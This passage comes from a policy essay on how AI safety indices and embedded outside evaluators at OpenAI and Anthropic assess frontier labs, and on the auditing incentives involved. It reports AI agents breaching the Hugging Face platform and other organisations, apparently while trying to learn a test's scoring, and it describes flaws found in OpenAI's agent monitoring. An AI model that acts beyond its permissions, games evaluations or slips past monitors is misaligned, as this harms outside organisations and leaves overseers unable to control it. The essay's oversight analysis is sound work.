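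ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the breach set off a wave of similar admissions, including one about an Australian government website. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack.

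The index came close to identifying the problem at OpenAI. The reviewers noticed that outside testing had finished only after broad use by the company's own staff, so the risks during that period went largely unassessed. They advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use began, which looks like good advice in hindsight. But OpenAI also came first in Risk Assessment, so a customer who looked only at the grades would have thought it assessed risks better than the other companies. The reviewers could criticise OpenAI's timing only because OpenAI, unlike the other companies, had disclosed it.

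The most relevant indicator, Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, measures whether a company has technical controls to detect and prevent misbehaviour by models its own staff use. It is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain, so with equal weights it would make up a twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company that improved by a whole letter grade on this indicator would then raise its overall score by only about 0.04.

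A company can also answer the survey truthfully and still leave readers too confident. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had successfully tested a rapid model rollback, including inside the company, in the previous 12 months. But a company can't roll back a misbehaving model until it knows about the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

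OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that government institutes in the US and Britain and several independent groups had worked with it on testing. Outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the company will notice when its agents do it.

Graders can take account of a failure like this once a company has admitted it. The July edition mentions an earlier incident in which an Alibaba Cloud system acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

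OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies, both disclosed breaches. This doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, because leading developers probably have more capable agents, run more of them and are more willing to admit failures. If a leading developer's agents were a tenth as likely as a weaker developer's to commit a breach on each task but carried out a hundred times as many tasks, they would still commit ten times as many breaches. To compare the two fairly, a grader would need to know how many tasks each company's agents had carried out, and that information would have to come from inside the companies.

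### Six days inside OpenAI

Investigators with inside access found out much more about the attack than any grader could have learned from a published policy. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated it with a researcher from another nonprofit. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

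But the investigators had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and later returned twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but this criticism comes from the investigators themselves.

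From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes by late October.

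OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. Earlier in the year, developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored AI use. METR could disclose only the private information those developers approved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

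This kind of secrecy limits what buyers can infer from silence. In the earlier example of an activist with proof, buyers could work out the truth because they knew when proof was missing. A reader who doesn't know that a company has removed something from a report can't infer anything from its absence.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to promise evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. The index's call for outside verification in July may have made the idea more familiar, but the attack is the more likely cause.

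Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, in the lowest. The next table compares both arrangements with the White House accord and with OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

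| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Material for a narrow investigation | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | Whatever they need to assess safety practices, if the company agrees |
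| What they may publish | Their findings, without approval but with narrow redactions | Only what Anthropic approves | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | They report to a committee of the company's board |
| Position in early December 2026 | Inside since October | Reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report when last reported | Started a four-month project in November | Companies due to hire them by December 31 |

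METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. If it does, readers will at least know that something is missing and that METR thought it should have been included.

An outside report by METR has also affected public debate. In November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. According to MPR News, the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led some people to call for new regulation.

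### What OpenAI's evaluators may not do

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has sent six people to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to get around the controls on them, and whether the company would notice.

Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve or reject individual members of the evaluators' teams.

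OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but agrees that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI now describes it as a way to meet its commitments under the accord and doesn't mention the earlier promise.

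I think the access is probably good enough to answer many of the questions OpenAI and the evaluators have agreed on. It is less suited to finding problems neither of them thought of, because evaluators often learn about those from an employee's chance remark.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

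Suppose that one in five of the remarks Apollo wants to publish would damage OpenAI. OpenAI declines to confirm nine in ten of the damaging remarks, and one in ten of the harmless ones because they might reveal trade secrets. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm a remark should raise their estimate of the chance that it was damaging from 20% to about 69%. So the rule protects OpenAI less than it seems to, although readers still won't know what the employee said.

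In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before publication. The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but customers who buy the service in the meantime won't know about the problem.

### Who chooses and who pays

In Gujarat, auditors reported much more truthfully after an experiment stopped factories from choosing and paying them. AI developers still choose their evaluators under all the arrangements in the table. An evaluator who wants to be invited back, or invited by another developer, has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once SecureBio finishes its review. Whatever Anthropic's intentions, this gives SecureBio a reason to write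 a review that Anthropic likes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to judge by this standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

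Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to consulting. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which should help if an evaluator hopes to work for the company later.

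Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would copy more of the Gujarat experiment. But few groups are qualified, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so random assignment might not change much. The shortage also gives METR some power to resist pressure, because a developer that lost METR's cooperation would struggle to find an equally credible replacement.

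### Deadlines and laws

The White House accord covers five of the nine companies that the institute grades, but not Mistral or the three Chinese companies. It covers xAI through its owner, SpaceX, even though xAI didn't answer the latest survey.

In October, the government's task force on the accord told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the companies, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. By the January date, they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether they are keeping to the accord.

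Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses the deadlines faces embarrassment at most.

State law can be stricter. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. The law also required audits of the factories in Gujarat, but their auditors still wrote false reports, so the rules on who picks and pays the auditor matter as much as the requirement itself. California's register of auditors may narrow the choice, but a company that can pick the most lenient auditor on it still has a good deal of influence.

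Congress is considering three bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract. But the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest.
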